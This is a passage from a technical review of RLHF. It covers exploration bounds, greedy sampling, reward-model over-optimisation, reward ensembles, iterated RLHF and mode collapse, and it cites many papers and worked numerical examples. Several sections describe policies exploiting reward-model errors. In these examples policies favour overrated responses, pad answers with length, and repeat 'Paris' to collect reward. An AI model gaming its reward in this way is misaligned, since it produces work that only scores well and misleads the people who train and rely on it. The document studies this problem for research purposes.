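where d is the number of features that determine the reward and δ is the allowed chance of failure. The coverage coefficient has disappeared. This result assumes that a response's reward is a weighted sum of known features, as if a story's score depended on its length, its narrator and whether it rhymed. A label on one story then provides information about every other story that shares those features. If an algorithm could look through all possible responses, it could choose a few that differ in useful ways, have those labelled, and work out the rewards of the rest. The number of labels depends on how many features there are, and not on how rare the best story is.

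The trouble is that an algorithm can't look through all possible responses. It has to get them by sampling, and Foster and colleagues prove that this puts coverage back into the running time. Unless an algorithm has a sizeable fraction of all possible responses labelled, then with enough features it needs, up to constants in the exponent,

T_comp ≥ min{ C_cov, exp(R_max/β) }

The proof uses a problem with a single hidden high-reward response. The algorithm may sample from any policy in its class, not just the reference model, but a policy is unlikely to produce the hidden response unless its parameters nearly match the true reward. The algorithm can either try parameter settings until one works, which takes exponentially many attempts in the number of features, or sample from the reference model until the response appears, which takes about C_cov draws.

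An algorithm can therefore learn from few labels without coverage, but it needs coverage to do so without too much computation. Foster and colleagues also show that the bound on computation is close to the best possible, since their algorithm SpannerSampling needs few labels and a number of samples that grows only polynomially with C_cov. XPO's updates, by contrast, require solving an optimisation problem that has no known efficient solution in general.

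Needing fewer labels helps most when the labels come from people or a slow proof checker. In that case, an algorithm that samples 10,000 responses and requests labels for about 50 saves a lot of time or money compared with one that requests all 10,000. In the policy-training step of ordinary RLHF, the reward model scores every sample using little compute, so the number of labels matters much less than the bound on sampling.

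The theorem also covers only algorithms that get their responses from the model. If a person or a stronger model supplies the hidden response, the algorithm doesn't have to search for it. Foster and colleagues also found a way to weaken the bound while still sampling from the model. If an ordinary token-by-token model can represent the optimal policy, the number of samples needed by an algorithm that explores step by step depends on coverage of individual tokens instead of the whole response. For a response that needs five separate tokens with a 1% chance each, this could mean five searches at odds of one in a hundred instead of one search at odds of one in ten billion.

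### When greedy sampling is enough

One result, however, seems to make deliberate exploration unnecessary. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies an algorithm with no exploration bonus. In each round, the algorithm samples one response from its current policy and one from the reference model, and a labeller compares them. It then refits its reward estimate to all the comparisons so far and uses the reward-tilted distribution for that estimate as its next policy. "Greedy" means that the algorithm uses its current estimate without accounting for uncertainty.

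They prove that regret, the total shortfall in penalised value over T rounds, grows only with the logarithm of T. In ordinary bandit problems, even good exploration methods can't do better than √T in the worst case.

The KL penalty makes the policy explore by keeping it random. In Foster and Rakhlin's example, a greedy learner tries the risky option once, gets a reward of 0, and then chooses the safe option, with its reward of 1/2, forever. With the KL penalty at β = 1 and a reference model split evenly between the two options, the tilted policy still chooses the risky option 38% of the time, so it soon corrects its estimate of that option without an exploration bonus.

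*When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) sharpens the argument and shows where the logarithm comes from. Near an optimum, small errors in the estimated rewards do little harm, and the shortfall in any round is at most 1/β times the average squared error of the estimate. The average is over responses from a tilted policy. Any two tilted policies give a response probabilities that differ by at most a fixed factor, so past samples are always informative about future ones. With t rounds of data, the squared error is at most about exp(2/β)/t, and the 1/t terms add up to roughly log T over T rounds.

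The drawback of greedy sampling is the fixed factor in its guarantee, which grows rapidly as β shrinks. Wu and colleagues acknowledge an extra factor of exp(1/β) when rewards are between 0 and 1, and Ji and colleagues write the full dependence as (1/β) · exp(2/β). The simpler factor, exp(1/β), is 2.7 at β = 1, about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and about 10^43 at β = 0.01. In the example with the safe and risky options, the greedy learner's chance of retrying the risky one falls from 38% at β = 1 to 0.7% at β = 0.1, and to about 2 in 10^22 at β = 0.01, where it is effectively stuck with the safe option.

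So the greedy result and the lower bound of Xie and colleagues are compatible. At β = 0.01, passive exploration fails on their example for about 134,000 rounds, and the greedy guarantee allows a shortfall far larger than any run of that length could produce. The lower bound concerns the exponentially long period before the guarantee becomes informative. Both results depend exponentially on R_max/β, though with different constants in the exponent.

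Adding a bonus for uncertainty removes the exponential term. The guarantees compared below assume rewards between 0 and 1 and leave out constants and some logarithms. N is the number of candidate reward functions, and D is the eluder dimension, which roughly measures how many times in a row a learner can mispredict the reward of a new response after fitting all the earlier ones.

| Method | Uncertainty bonus | Bound on total regret after T rounds |
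|---|---|---|
| Greedy sampling, Wu and colleagues | No | (1/β) · exp(2/β) · D · log(N·T) |
| Greedy sampling, Wang and colleagues | No | (1/β) · exp(2/β) · log T · log(N·T) |
| Earlier upper-confidence-bound method, as listed by Ji and colleagues | Yes | (1/β) · D · log T · log N |
| Upper confidence bound with K separate options, Ji and colleagues | Yes | (1/β) · K · (log T)² |

Ji and colleagues also prove a nearly matching lower bound for the last case. They show that when β is very small, the regret no longer depends on it and stays at about √(KT), as in an ordinary bandit problem.

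Wang and colleagues point out that greedy sampling has the better guarantee when the penalty is strong, because their bound for it doesn't contain D, and that the bonus has the better guarantee as the penalty weakens. The changeover is roughly where exp(2/β) equals D, so greedy sampling has the better bound for β above about 0.29 if D is 1,000, and above about 0.14 if D is a million. These comparisons are between proven bounds, and the algorithms may do better than their bounds.

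In Wu and colleagues' experiments, greedy sampling had only slightly higher total regret than methods with an exploration bonus. But the experiments used six fixed actions and β = 1. With that β and rewards between 0 and 1, the best policy can make an action at most 2.7 times as likely as the reference model does, so there was no rare good response to find. The experiments therefore don't show whether greedy sampling would miss one.

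Regret here is the distance from the penalised optimum, which is close to the reference model when the penalty is strong. This is partly why greedy sampling is sufficient, and it limits what the greedy result can mean for RLHF. Ji and colleagues caution that an algorithm with low penalised regret may do poorly on plain reward. In the example with A, B and C, a learner at β = 1 can ignore C and lose almost nothing, because the penalty makes C not worth using.

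The greedy algorithm also gets its new policy without training. Once it has estimated the rewards, it samples from the exact reward-tilted distribution, which is easy to compute with six actions but impossible to compute directly for a language model. If a reward model already gives C a score of 5 and β is 0.25, the algorithm chooses C 99% of the time from the first round, whereas real RLHF has to find C by sampling. The greedy result is therefore about gathering human judgements, and it relies on the assumption that responses a fixed reward model would score highly can be found without a search.

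### A different exponential

The theory of RLHF contains another, similar-looking exponential factor, exp(R_max), which is unrelated to the KL penalty or to coverage. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace it to the Bradley-Terry model. When one response is much better than another, it wins nearly every comparison, so it is hard to learn from the results how much better it is. A response wins 99.97% of the time if it scores 8 points above its opponent and 99.995% of the time if it scores 10 points above, and telling those two cases apart takes thousands of comparisons.

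Several algorithms, including XPO and the greedy algorithm, compare new responses with responses from the reference model. As the policy improves, the reference responses become too weak for the comparisons to be informative. Chen and colleagues' algorithm periodically switches to comparing new responses with those from a more recent version of the policy, and its bonus favours responses that are likely to win comparisons instead of those with a high estimated reward. The amount of data it needs grows only polynomially with R_max, which Xie and colleagues had suspected might be impossible.

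Better opponents make each comparison more informative, but they don't make the policy more likely to write C. The relevant quantities for that are the coverage coefficient and its ceiling, exp(R_max/β). Lambert notes that open-instruct, a public training codebase, uses β = 0.05. At that value, the ceiling would be about 485 million even if rewards spanned only one point, and the greedy guarantee would be useless. The actual coefficient is probably far below the ceiling for many everyday prompts, because a well-trained reference model already writes good answers fairly often.

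## Reward-model errors on unfamiliar responses

The example with responses A, B and C assumed that the reward model's scores were correct. But the scores are unreliable for responses unlike any that labellers have compared. Training on them makes the policy more likely to produce responses that were scored too high, and the policy misses the chance to learn good responses that were scored too low.

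Suppose there is a fourth response, D, which is as rare as C and worthless. Its true reward is 0, but the reward model gives it 6. (B's reference probability drops from 9.99% to 9.98% to make room for it.) The best policy under the KL penalty then behaves as follows:

| Policy | Probability of D | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.01% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 1.2% | 1.31 | 1.23 |
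| Optimum at β = 0.7 | 8.6% | 1.79 | 1.28 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 53% | 4.13 | 0.93 |
| Optimum at β = 0.25 | 98% | 5.98 | 0.09 |

As the penalty coefficient β falls, the score keeps rising while the true reward rises slightly and then collapses. Overrating a single response that has a probability of one in ten thousand is enough to cause this over-optimisation. Overrating a response by 6 points multiplies its weight in the reward-tilted distribution by exp(6/β), which is about 400 at β = 1 and 26 billion at β = 0.25. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact expression for the true reward lost to such errors, and it contains the same exponential factor.

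The table describes the optimum, but a real policy reaches it only if it samples D, which is exactly as hard to sample as C. A search too narrow to find C therefore also protects the policy from D, and an algorithm that looks for novel responses will find both.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that this protection exists but weakens as training continues. They compare two simplified policies trained on reward functions that differ only on responses the starting policy rarely writes. The policies stay close together for a while, even if every possible response contributes to the gradient. But the guarantee holds only if the starting policy's probability of writing those responses is below a threshold that shrinks exponentially with training time.

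### Reward models that agree until the policy changes

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how well preference data determines the scores that reward models give unfamiliar responses. They pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in their random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same comparisons. At the largest of three model sizes, the resulting 25 reward models were about equally accurate at predicting labellers' choices between summaries, with a mean accuracy of 71.4% and a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

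When used to select the best of sixteen responses, two reward models from different pretraining runs selected different ones more than half the time. As Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy against one reward model, the 25 models' rankings of its responses diverged, especially under a weak KL penalty. The comparisons used to train the reward models had left the scores of those responses largely undetermined, so the policy was learning the quirks of one reward model.

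*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls reward-model errors on unfamiliar responses decision-dependent, because optimising the policy changes which responses the reward model has to extrapolate to. Good performance on held-out comparisons is weak evidence that the reward model will correctly score the responses the policy writes later.

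### The "gold" reward experiments

Measuring over-optimisation directly would require human judgements at many points in many training runs. To avoid this expense, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They defined its score as the true, or "gold", reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the pairs. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-N or PPO without a KL penalty, and tracked the gold score.

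The gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fitted the results:

best-of-N: gain in gold score = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gain in gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, a is the rate of early improvement and b determines how soon the proxy's errors offset it. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and loses its whole gain at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and loses its whole gain at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite. The best-of-N curve passed a more demanding test, because Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to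 N = 1,000 and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

The true reward can fall only if the relation between score and quality changes as the policy moves. Random noise in the scores isn't enough. If a proxy's score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, then selecting responses that score 2 points higher gains 1 point of true reward on average. Half of the apparent improvement is noise, but further selection still raises the true reward. Gao and colleagues illustrate a changing relation with a reward model trained on responses where longer answers were always better. The model learns to score longer answers higher in general, so the policy keeps adding text long after this has stopped improving the answers.

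Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so policies could be optimised further against them. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. Policy size mattered surprisingly little. A 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion parameters.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same gold score, so an amount that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

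The experiments probably underestimate the problem because their gold reward also comes from a reward model. They therefore leave out every case where labellers choose a response that only appears to be what they want.

### The same curve in later work

The gold score also rises and then falls in methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements as the gold score. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same pattern with rubric rewards, which score an answer against a written list of criteria. In its medical experiment, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the same policy's score under the training reward rose to 72%.

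Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the curves depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the best achievable gain in true reward is roughly proportional to

√( min{ log M, K } )

The log M term comes from a simple model in which M comparisons cover at most 2M responses and provide no information about any others. If true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution, the best of 2M draws is only about √(2 · log 2M) standard deviations above the average. Beyond a KL allowance of log M, the policy has no more reliable information to use.

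Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model measured how the peak gain depends on M, the number of comparisons, for M between 600 and 300,000. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact form. Under the idealised √(log M) law, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit on the gain by only about 40%.

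The theory assumes that a comparison provides no information about other responses, but real reward models generalise. The experiments cover only best-of-N and reweighting samples from a frozen model, so they don't test the rule on a trained policy. Still, the results give developers a reason to stop optimising early, however much computing power they have, because the safe amount of optimisation depends on how many comparisons they have collected and grows very slowly with that number.

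### When an accurate reward model teaches slowly

A reward model can also fail by scoring the policy's usual responses too much alike. The relevant quantity is the reward variance, the average squared distance of a response's score from the policy's mean score on that prompt. In the simplest kind of policy, which has one adjustable number for each response, the gradient for response y is

π(y|x) · ( r(x, y) − average score )

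Take a prompt with one good response and one bad one:

| Probability of the good response | Scores, good and bad | Reward variance | Gradient for the good response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 and 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.51 and 0.50 | 0.000025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.01% | 1 and 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The reward model ranks the responses correctly in all three cases. In the second, training takes a hundred times as long as in the first because the scores are so close. In the third, the scores are far apart, but the policy hardly ever writes the good response, so training has little variation to use, as with response C.

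Multiplying every score by 100 would fix the second case, but it would also make any KL penalty 100 times weaker relative to the reward. Rescaling doesn't help when most of the reward model's range is taken up by responses the policy never writes, for instance when gibberish scores −10 and every sensible answer scores about 0.5.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that low reward variance slows training no matter how accurate the reward model is. The time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises this lower limit tenfold. For best-of-N, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, because the selected response depends only on the ranking.

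An experiment tested this by treating one strong reward model as the truth and training a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against several alternatives, all rescaled to a common range. One alternative kept the true ranking, so its accuracy was 100%, but squeezed the scores together, which left a reward variance of 0.111. Another, trained on comparisons of the policy's own responses, ranked such responses correctly only 66% of the time but had a variance of 0.630. The less accurate model improved the policy's true reward much faster. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on a learned proxy even worked better than training on the true reward, which had a variance of 0.256.

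Accuracy still matters despite these results. With long enough training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and could start to fall. In a further test with publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own score, but that gain did not carry over to the true reward because the model was inaccurate. Across the main experiment, the average of variance and accuracy predicted the early gain in true reward better than either alone (a correlation of 0.94, against 0.83 for variance alone). That comparison covers only a handful of reward models, one of which was designed to be accurate but uninformative.

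Shang and colleagues describe a related problem. In the original example with A, B and C, the initial gradient for B is about 230 times as large as for C, because B is far more common and also better than average. Training can concentrate on B and then take a very long time to shift away from it. Some reward-model errors are therefore useful. If the model wrongly scored B low, training would not concentrate on B, and the policy could reach C sooner. For the same reason, partial credit can slow training if the starting policy writes partly correct answers much more often than fully correct ones.

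### A stronger penalty or several reward models

The easiest way to guard against over-optimisation is to increase β, the weight on the KL penalty. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this worked no better than stopping early, because runs with and without the penalty had the same gold score at a given KL divergence. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. A strong penalty keeps the policy away from good unfamiliar responses as well as bad ones.

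Another option is to train several reward models and distrust scores on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five that differed only in their random seeds. They combined the scores either by taking the lowest or by subtracting a penalty for disagreement:

combined score = mean of the five scores − w · variance of the five scores

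In a gold-model experiment with 25% of the labels deliberately wrong, both rules prevented over-optimisation in best-of-N and improved the final result by up to about 75% over a single reward model. With PPO, the rules also needed a KL penalty, but a weight of 0.01 was enough. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the policy's final quality.

Suppose the five models score D at 6, 0, 1, 0 and 1. With w = 0.5, which worked best for Coste and colleagues in best-of-N, D's combined score is −0.9, so training does not favour it. But C is unfamiliar too. If its scores are 5, 2, 6, 1 and 4, its mean is 3.6 and its combined score is 1.9, just below the 2 that B gets when all five models agree on it. The ensemble protects the policy from D but also steers it away from C. Deliberate exploration instead treats the disagreement as a reason to try C or ask a labeller about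 it.

Ensembles also can't detect an error that all their members share. Eisenstein and colleagues, who used human comparisons instead of a gold model, found that their ensembles beat single reward models but still rewarded bad habits: summarisers trained for factual accuracy wrote too little, those trained for general quality wrote too much, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as an ensemble of independently trained models grows, the policy's true reward approaches what it would get from their average score, and any bias in that average remains. Ensembles whose members came from separate pretraining runs worked better than those that shared one, but pretraining five models takes far more compute than fine-tuning one model five times.

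### Fresh comparisons on the new policy's responses

A labeller who compares D with an ordinary answer provides new information about D, which neither a penalty nor an ensemble does. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected fresh human feedback and updated their reward models and policies about once a week.

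Razin and colleagues' measurements suggest that such data helps with both kinds of failure. Their reward model trained on the policy's own responses had twice the reward variance of one trained on responses from an existing dataset (0.630 against 0.314), and it ranked the policy's responses more accurately (66.0% against 58.7%). It was less accurate on the existing dataset, so a standard benchmark would have favoured the reward model less suited to training the policy.

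Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit of refreshing the reward model. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the predicted gain is

d · (a − b · log d + b · log k)

This equals k times the gain from a single round of length d/k, so four rounds could reach a peak four times as high. The prediction assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that each round starts from the previous round's policy.

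Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with small models and a gold reward, and found modest gains. After one round, the policy's gold score fell below zero when its KL divergence exceeded about 200, but after four rounds the score stayed positive. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

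The best method pooled the comparisons from every round and restarted the policy from the supervised model each time. Continuing from the latest policy, as the formula assumes, performed worst. Once a policy had over-optimised, later reward models could not correct it, partly because its responses had become too uniform. Restarting is safer but discards what the policy has learned, and the reward model takes longer to train as the pool grows. Exploration is also still passive, so responses that the policy never samples remain unjudged.

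Refreshing the reward model is expensive, so researchers have tried to do it without labellers. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) give the reward model access to the policy's internal activations and retrain only a small part of the reward model after each policy update. They found that the reward model's scores for different responses grew more similar during training, so their loss also spreads out the scores within each group of responses. Adding the method to a standard policy-gradient algorithm raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 5.2 to 8.0 points, with little extra computation.

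The update needs no new labels because it takes the highest-scoring response in each group as the winner and the lowest-scoring one as the loser. This can help the reward model adapt to changes in the policy's style, but it can't correct a confident mistake. If D wrongly gets the highest score in its group, the update treats it as the winner and raises its score further.

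## Effects on the variety of responses

If you ask a fine-tuned chatbot for a story ten times, you may get ten versions of much the same story. In severe cases, called mode collapse, the policy puts nearly all its probability on a few responses even where many others would be as good. Weak exploration is one of several causes, since training can't reinforce a response that the policy never samples. But better exploration would sometimes leave the policy with less variety.

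### Measuring variety

A policy can repeat itself on one prompt, or it can answer many different prompts in the same way. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured both. They sampled sixteen responses to each of 500 prompts, scored the variety of each set and averaged the results. For variety across prompts, they took one response per prompt and scored the whole pool. They used three scores:

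- Wording: how many different sequences of one to five words the responses contain, corrected for length.
- Meaning: a network turns each response into a vector, and the score is 1 minus the average similarity between vectors.
- Logic: another network checks sentences from different responses against each other, and the score rises with contradictions and falls when one sentence implies another.

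Wording and meaning can come apart. "The hero sailed home" and "Our protagonist returned by boat" share no words but tell the same story.

Entropy measures variety from the policy's probabilities instead of its finished text. At each token,

H = − sum over tokens v of π(v | x, text so far) · log π(v | x, text so far)

and researchers usually average this over all the tokens in a batch of responses. The quantity exp(H) is an effective number of choices. It equals 1 when the policy is certain of the next token and 16 when it splits evenly among sixteen. Entropy is easy to track during training, but a policy could choose freely among words at every step and still give every story the same ending.

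### Supervised fine-tuning, best-of-N and RLHF

Kirk and colleagues compared a supervised model, best-of-16 sampling from that model, and RLHF with PPO and β = 0.05. All three started from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and GPT-4 judged the responses. They trained the summarising models on Reddit posts and tested them on both Reddit posts and news articles. They also tested the instruction-following models on requests with several linked steps, which were unlike the training data.

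RLHF beat supervised fine-tuning on every test set, and its performance held up much better on the multi-step requests. Best-of-16 summarised better than RLHF but followed instructions less well.

RLHF's summaries of any one post were much less varied in wording and meaning, though not in logic. The paper gives exact figures for a parallel experiment with OPT, an older model family. These are the scores at the largest size, 6.7 billion parameters:

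| Score | Supervised, one prompt | RLHF, one prompt | Supervised, across prompts | RLHF, across prompts | Best-of-64, across prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Meaning | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Logic | 0.06 | −1.54 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

A meaning score of 0.06 corresponds to an average similarity of 0.94, so the sixteen summaries of a post were nearly interchangeable. RLHF did not reduce the OPT model's variety across prompts. It slightly reduced the LLaMA model's, which Kirk and colleagues present as the first rigorous demonstration that RLHF pushes a model towards one style whatever the input. Because the OPT model showed no such loss, this finding is weaker than their finding that RLHF reduces variety among responses to the same prompt.

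Best-of-N uses the same reward model as RLHF but does not train the policy, so it could show whether the reward model's preferences alone make responses less varied. Best-of-16 responses were about as varied across prompts as those of the supervised LLaMA model. But Kirk and colleagues did not report how varied best-of-16 responses to a single prompt were, and RLHF reduced that kind of variety the most.

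The evidence also comes entirely from summaries, and good summaries of the same post should be similar. Early tests on instruction following found no meaningful differences, possibly because the scores are suited to short texts.

Raising the KL penalty coefficient β from 0.01 to 1 made the summaries less varied and generally worse. This is odd, because a larger β moves the best policy closer to the supervised model, whose summaries were more varied. The runs with a strong penalty probably ended far from their optimum.

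### Newer models

In a more recent experiment, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues found a much smaller loss of variety (*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, 2025). They trained Qwen3-1.7B against a learned reward model and tested it on creative questions. With a simple policy-gradient method, the score for variety of wording rose from 0.413 to 0.514, while the score for variety of meaning fell from 0.220 to 0.192. Someone who checked only the wording would have wrongly concluded that training had made the model more varied. The average number of functionally different answers fell from 4.01 to 3.88, well within the margin of error.

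Models from different companies also give similar responses. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) sampled 50 responses to each open-ended request from each of 25 models. On average, the 50 most similar responses to a request came from about eight models, whereas they would all have come from a single model if the models had nothing in common.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the original study used responses to unrelated prompts as its baseline. Any two answers to the same question share a topic, so they will look similar compared with that baseline. Some similarity remains after accounting for this, and Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind is real. They also reject the original study's best-known example, in which metaphors about time supposedly fell into two clusters. Neither study isolates the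 effect of RLHF, since models trained on similar text would resemble each other even without it.

### Collapse with a perfect search

Korbak and colleagues argue that without a KL penalty, a policy would end up with a single response even if it explored perfectly. If a reward model scores one poem 3.2 and a thousand others 3.1, the policy gets the highest average score only by writing the first poem every time.

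This argument applies only when there is a unique best response. When an answer checker gives every correct solution a reward of 1, any mix of correct solutions is optimal, but training can still collapse. Korbak cites an experiment that rewarded a model for any sentence containing the word "Paris". One mention was enough to earn the reward, but the model learned to repeat the word as often as it could.

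With a KL penalty, the optimal policy is the reward-tilted distribution, which gives some probability to every response the reference model can write. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this distribution is still very concentrated at common settings. If the reference model is equally likely to write two responses, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the optimal policy about 10^43 times as likely to write the better one when β = 0.001, which they describe as commonly used. Even with Kirk and colleagues' larger β of 0.05, a reward gap of 1 makes the better response 485 million times as likely, though people would still choose the worse one about a quarter of the time at that gap.

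If the rewards are equal, β has no effect on the odds. A correct solution that the reference model writes fifteen times as often as another stays fifteen times as likely in the optimum. Finding the rarer solution doesn't change this, so GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that the problem isn't exploration. Their remedy changes only the rewards. For each response y that scores above a threshold, they use

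adjusted reward = r(x, z) + β · log( π_ref(y_z|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

where y_z is the high-scoring response in the batch that the reference model is most likely to write, and r(x, z) is its reward. The second term exactly cancels y's lower starting probability, so every good response is equally likely in the new optimum.

In one test, a 3-billion-parameter model was rewarded for writing either "1" or "2". Under ordinary training, the model ended up writing only one of the two in all but one run. With the adjusted reward, it wrote both about equally often in many runs.

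Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which the starting model favoured. The others must have settled on 2, which the ordinary optimum never favours, so the objective can't be the whole explanation. Chance probably contributed. If early batches happen to contain many 2s, the updates make 2 more likely, and later batches contain even more of them.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes mode collapse to the objective. It argues that maximising average reward creates a pressure toward collapse, which the KL penalty only opposes. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's probability of producing it, so that an outcome with twice the reward ends up twice as likely instead of taking nearly all the probability.

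Weak exploration can either reduce variety or preserve it. In the earlier example, A was the usual response, B was somewhat better, and C was excellent but had a probability of one in ten thousand. Taking the entropy over whole responses, exp(H) gives the effective number of responses the policy uses:

| Policy | Training finds C | Training never samples C |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model, before training | 1.4 | 1.4 |
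| Optimum at β = 1 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Optimum at β = 0.25 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

At β = 0.5, the optimal policy is more varied than the reference model because it produces B and C more often, and a run that never finds C loses part of that added variety. At β = 0.25, a run that finds C learns to produce it almost every time, so a run that misses C ends up more varied. Low variety in a trained policy is therefore poor evidence that the run explored little.

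### The case of text-davinci-002

One of the best-known examples of collapse came from a model that OpenAI had not trained with reinforcement learning. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), by the pseudonymous researcher janus, documented the behaviour of text-davinci-002, a descendant of GPT-3. When asked whether bugs are real, the model replied in almost identical words each time that there was no one answer, and it often gave its next token a probability above 99%. When asked for a random whole number up to 100, it strongly favoured 97, while the original GPT-3 spread its choices fairly evenly.

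Raising the sampling temperature, which flattens the probabilities, did not restore the lost variety. A temperature of 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the output soon became incoherent. The model also tended to return to its usual answer after janus edited the text partway through.

The post's original title attributed all this to RLHF, which janus corrected in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. OpenAI had just published a description of the method, which was supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model samples that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Such training can narrow a policy for much the same reason as a reward does. If labellers give top ratings only to cautious answers that take no side, a model that imitates the top-rated samples will learn to write them too.

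However, the comparison doesn't rule out reinforcement learning as the cause of the collapse. Jan Leike of OpenAI said that the samples came from a mix of previously trained models. If some of those were RLHF models, text-davinci-002 may have copied the collapse from them.

*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse* repeated some of the tests on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with PPO. This model did not settle on 97. Across several prompts for random numbers, none of the three models (the base model and two fine-tuned ones) was consistently the most random.

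One commenter disagreed, having found that text-davinci-003 wrote a far narrower range of poetry than its predecessor. They also doubted that token entropy could detect the problem, and recalled a model that ended every story with a wedding party. This is a good objection because how randomly a model picks a number is weak evidence of how many kinds of poem it will write. Still, the case shows that collapse can occur without a policy gradient, so PPO's weak exploration can't be its only cause.

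### Falling entropy and later exploration

Narrowing the range of responses weakens later passive exploration, even when weak exploration didn't start the narrowing. Suppose training lowers the probability of an unusual approach from 10% to 1%. The chance that at least one of eight responses uses it then falls from 57% to 8%, which leaves fewer opportunities to find out that the approach works.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured how quickly entropy falls. They trained 11 base models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and coding problems with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the improvement in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. By step 800, both figures were above 90%. The same simple curve fitted every run:

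R = −a · exp(H) + b

In the equation R = b − a exp(H), R is accuracy on held-out problems, H is the average token entropy, and a and b depend on the model and the data. Since exp(H) is roughly the number of tokens the policy is choosing among, accuracy rises by a each time that number falls by one. When H reaches 0, the number can fall no further, and accuracy stops at b − a.

Cui and colleagues trace the fall in entropy to a covariance between how likely a token is and how much better than average its reward is. Suppose a policy splits 90% to 10% between two tokens. If the common token has the higher reward, the update makes the split more lopsided and entropy falls, whereas entropy rises if the rare token has the higher reward. The first case is more common because a competent starting model is usually right when it is confident.

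A policy that has learned the right answers should be more certain, so the curve alone doesn't prove that falling entropy stops progress. A better test is to slow the fall and see whether accuracy improves. Cui and colleagues did this by restricting updates on the tokens with the highest covariance, which kept entropy higher and improved results in mathematics. Adding a reward for entropy did not work.

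The effect of losing entropy depends on where in a response it is lost. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found that entropy is higher at words that connect steps of reasoning, such as "because" and "however", and when a model checks its own work. Rare solutions also tended to come with higher entropy. Losing entropy can also worsen a model's calibration, which is how well its confidence predicts whether it is right. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), models whose entropy fell further were worse calibrated.

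These measurements come from training on verifiable rewards. The sampling problem also occurs in RLHF, but the curve may differ there because a KL penalty and earlier stopping limit how far the policy moves.

### When variety matters

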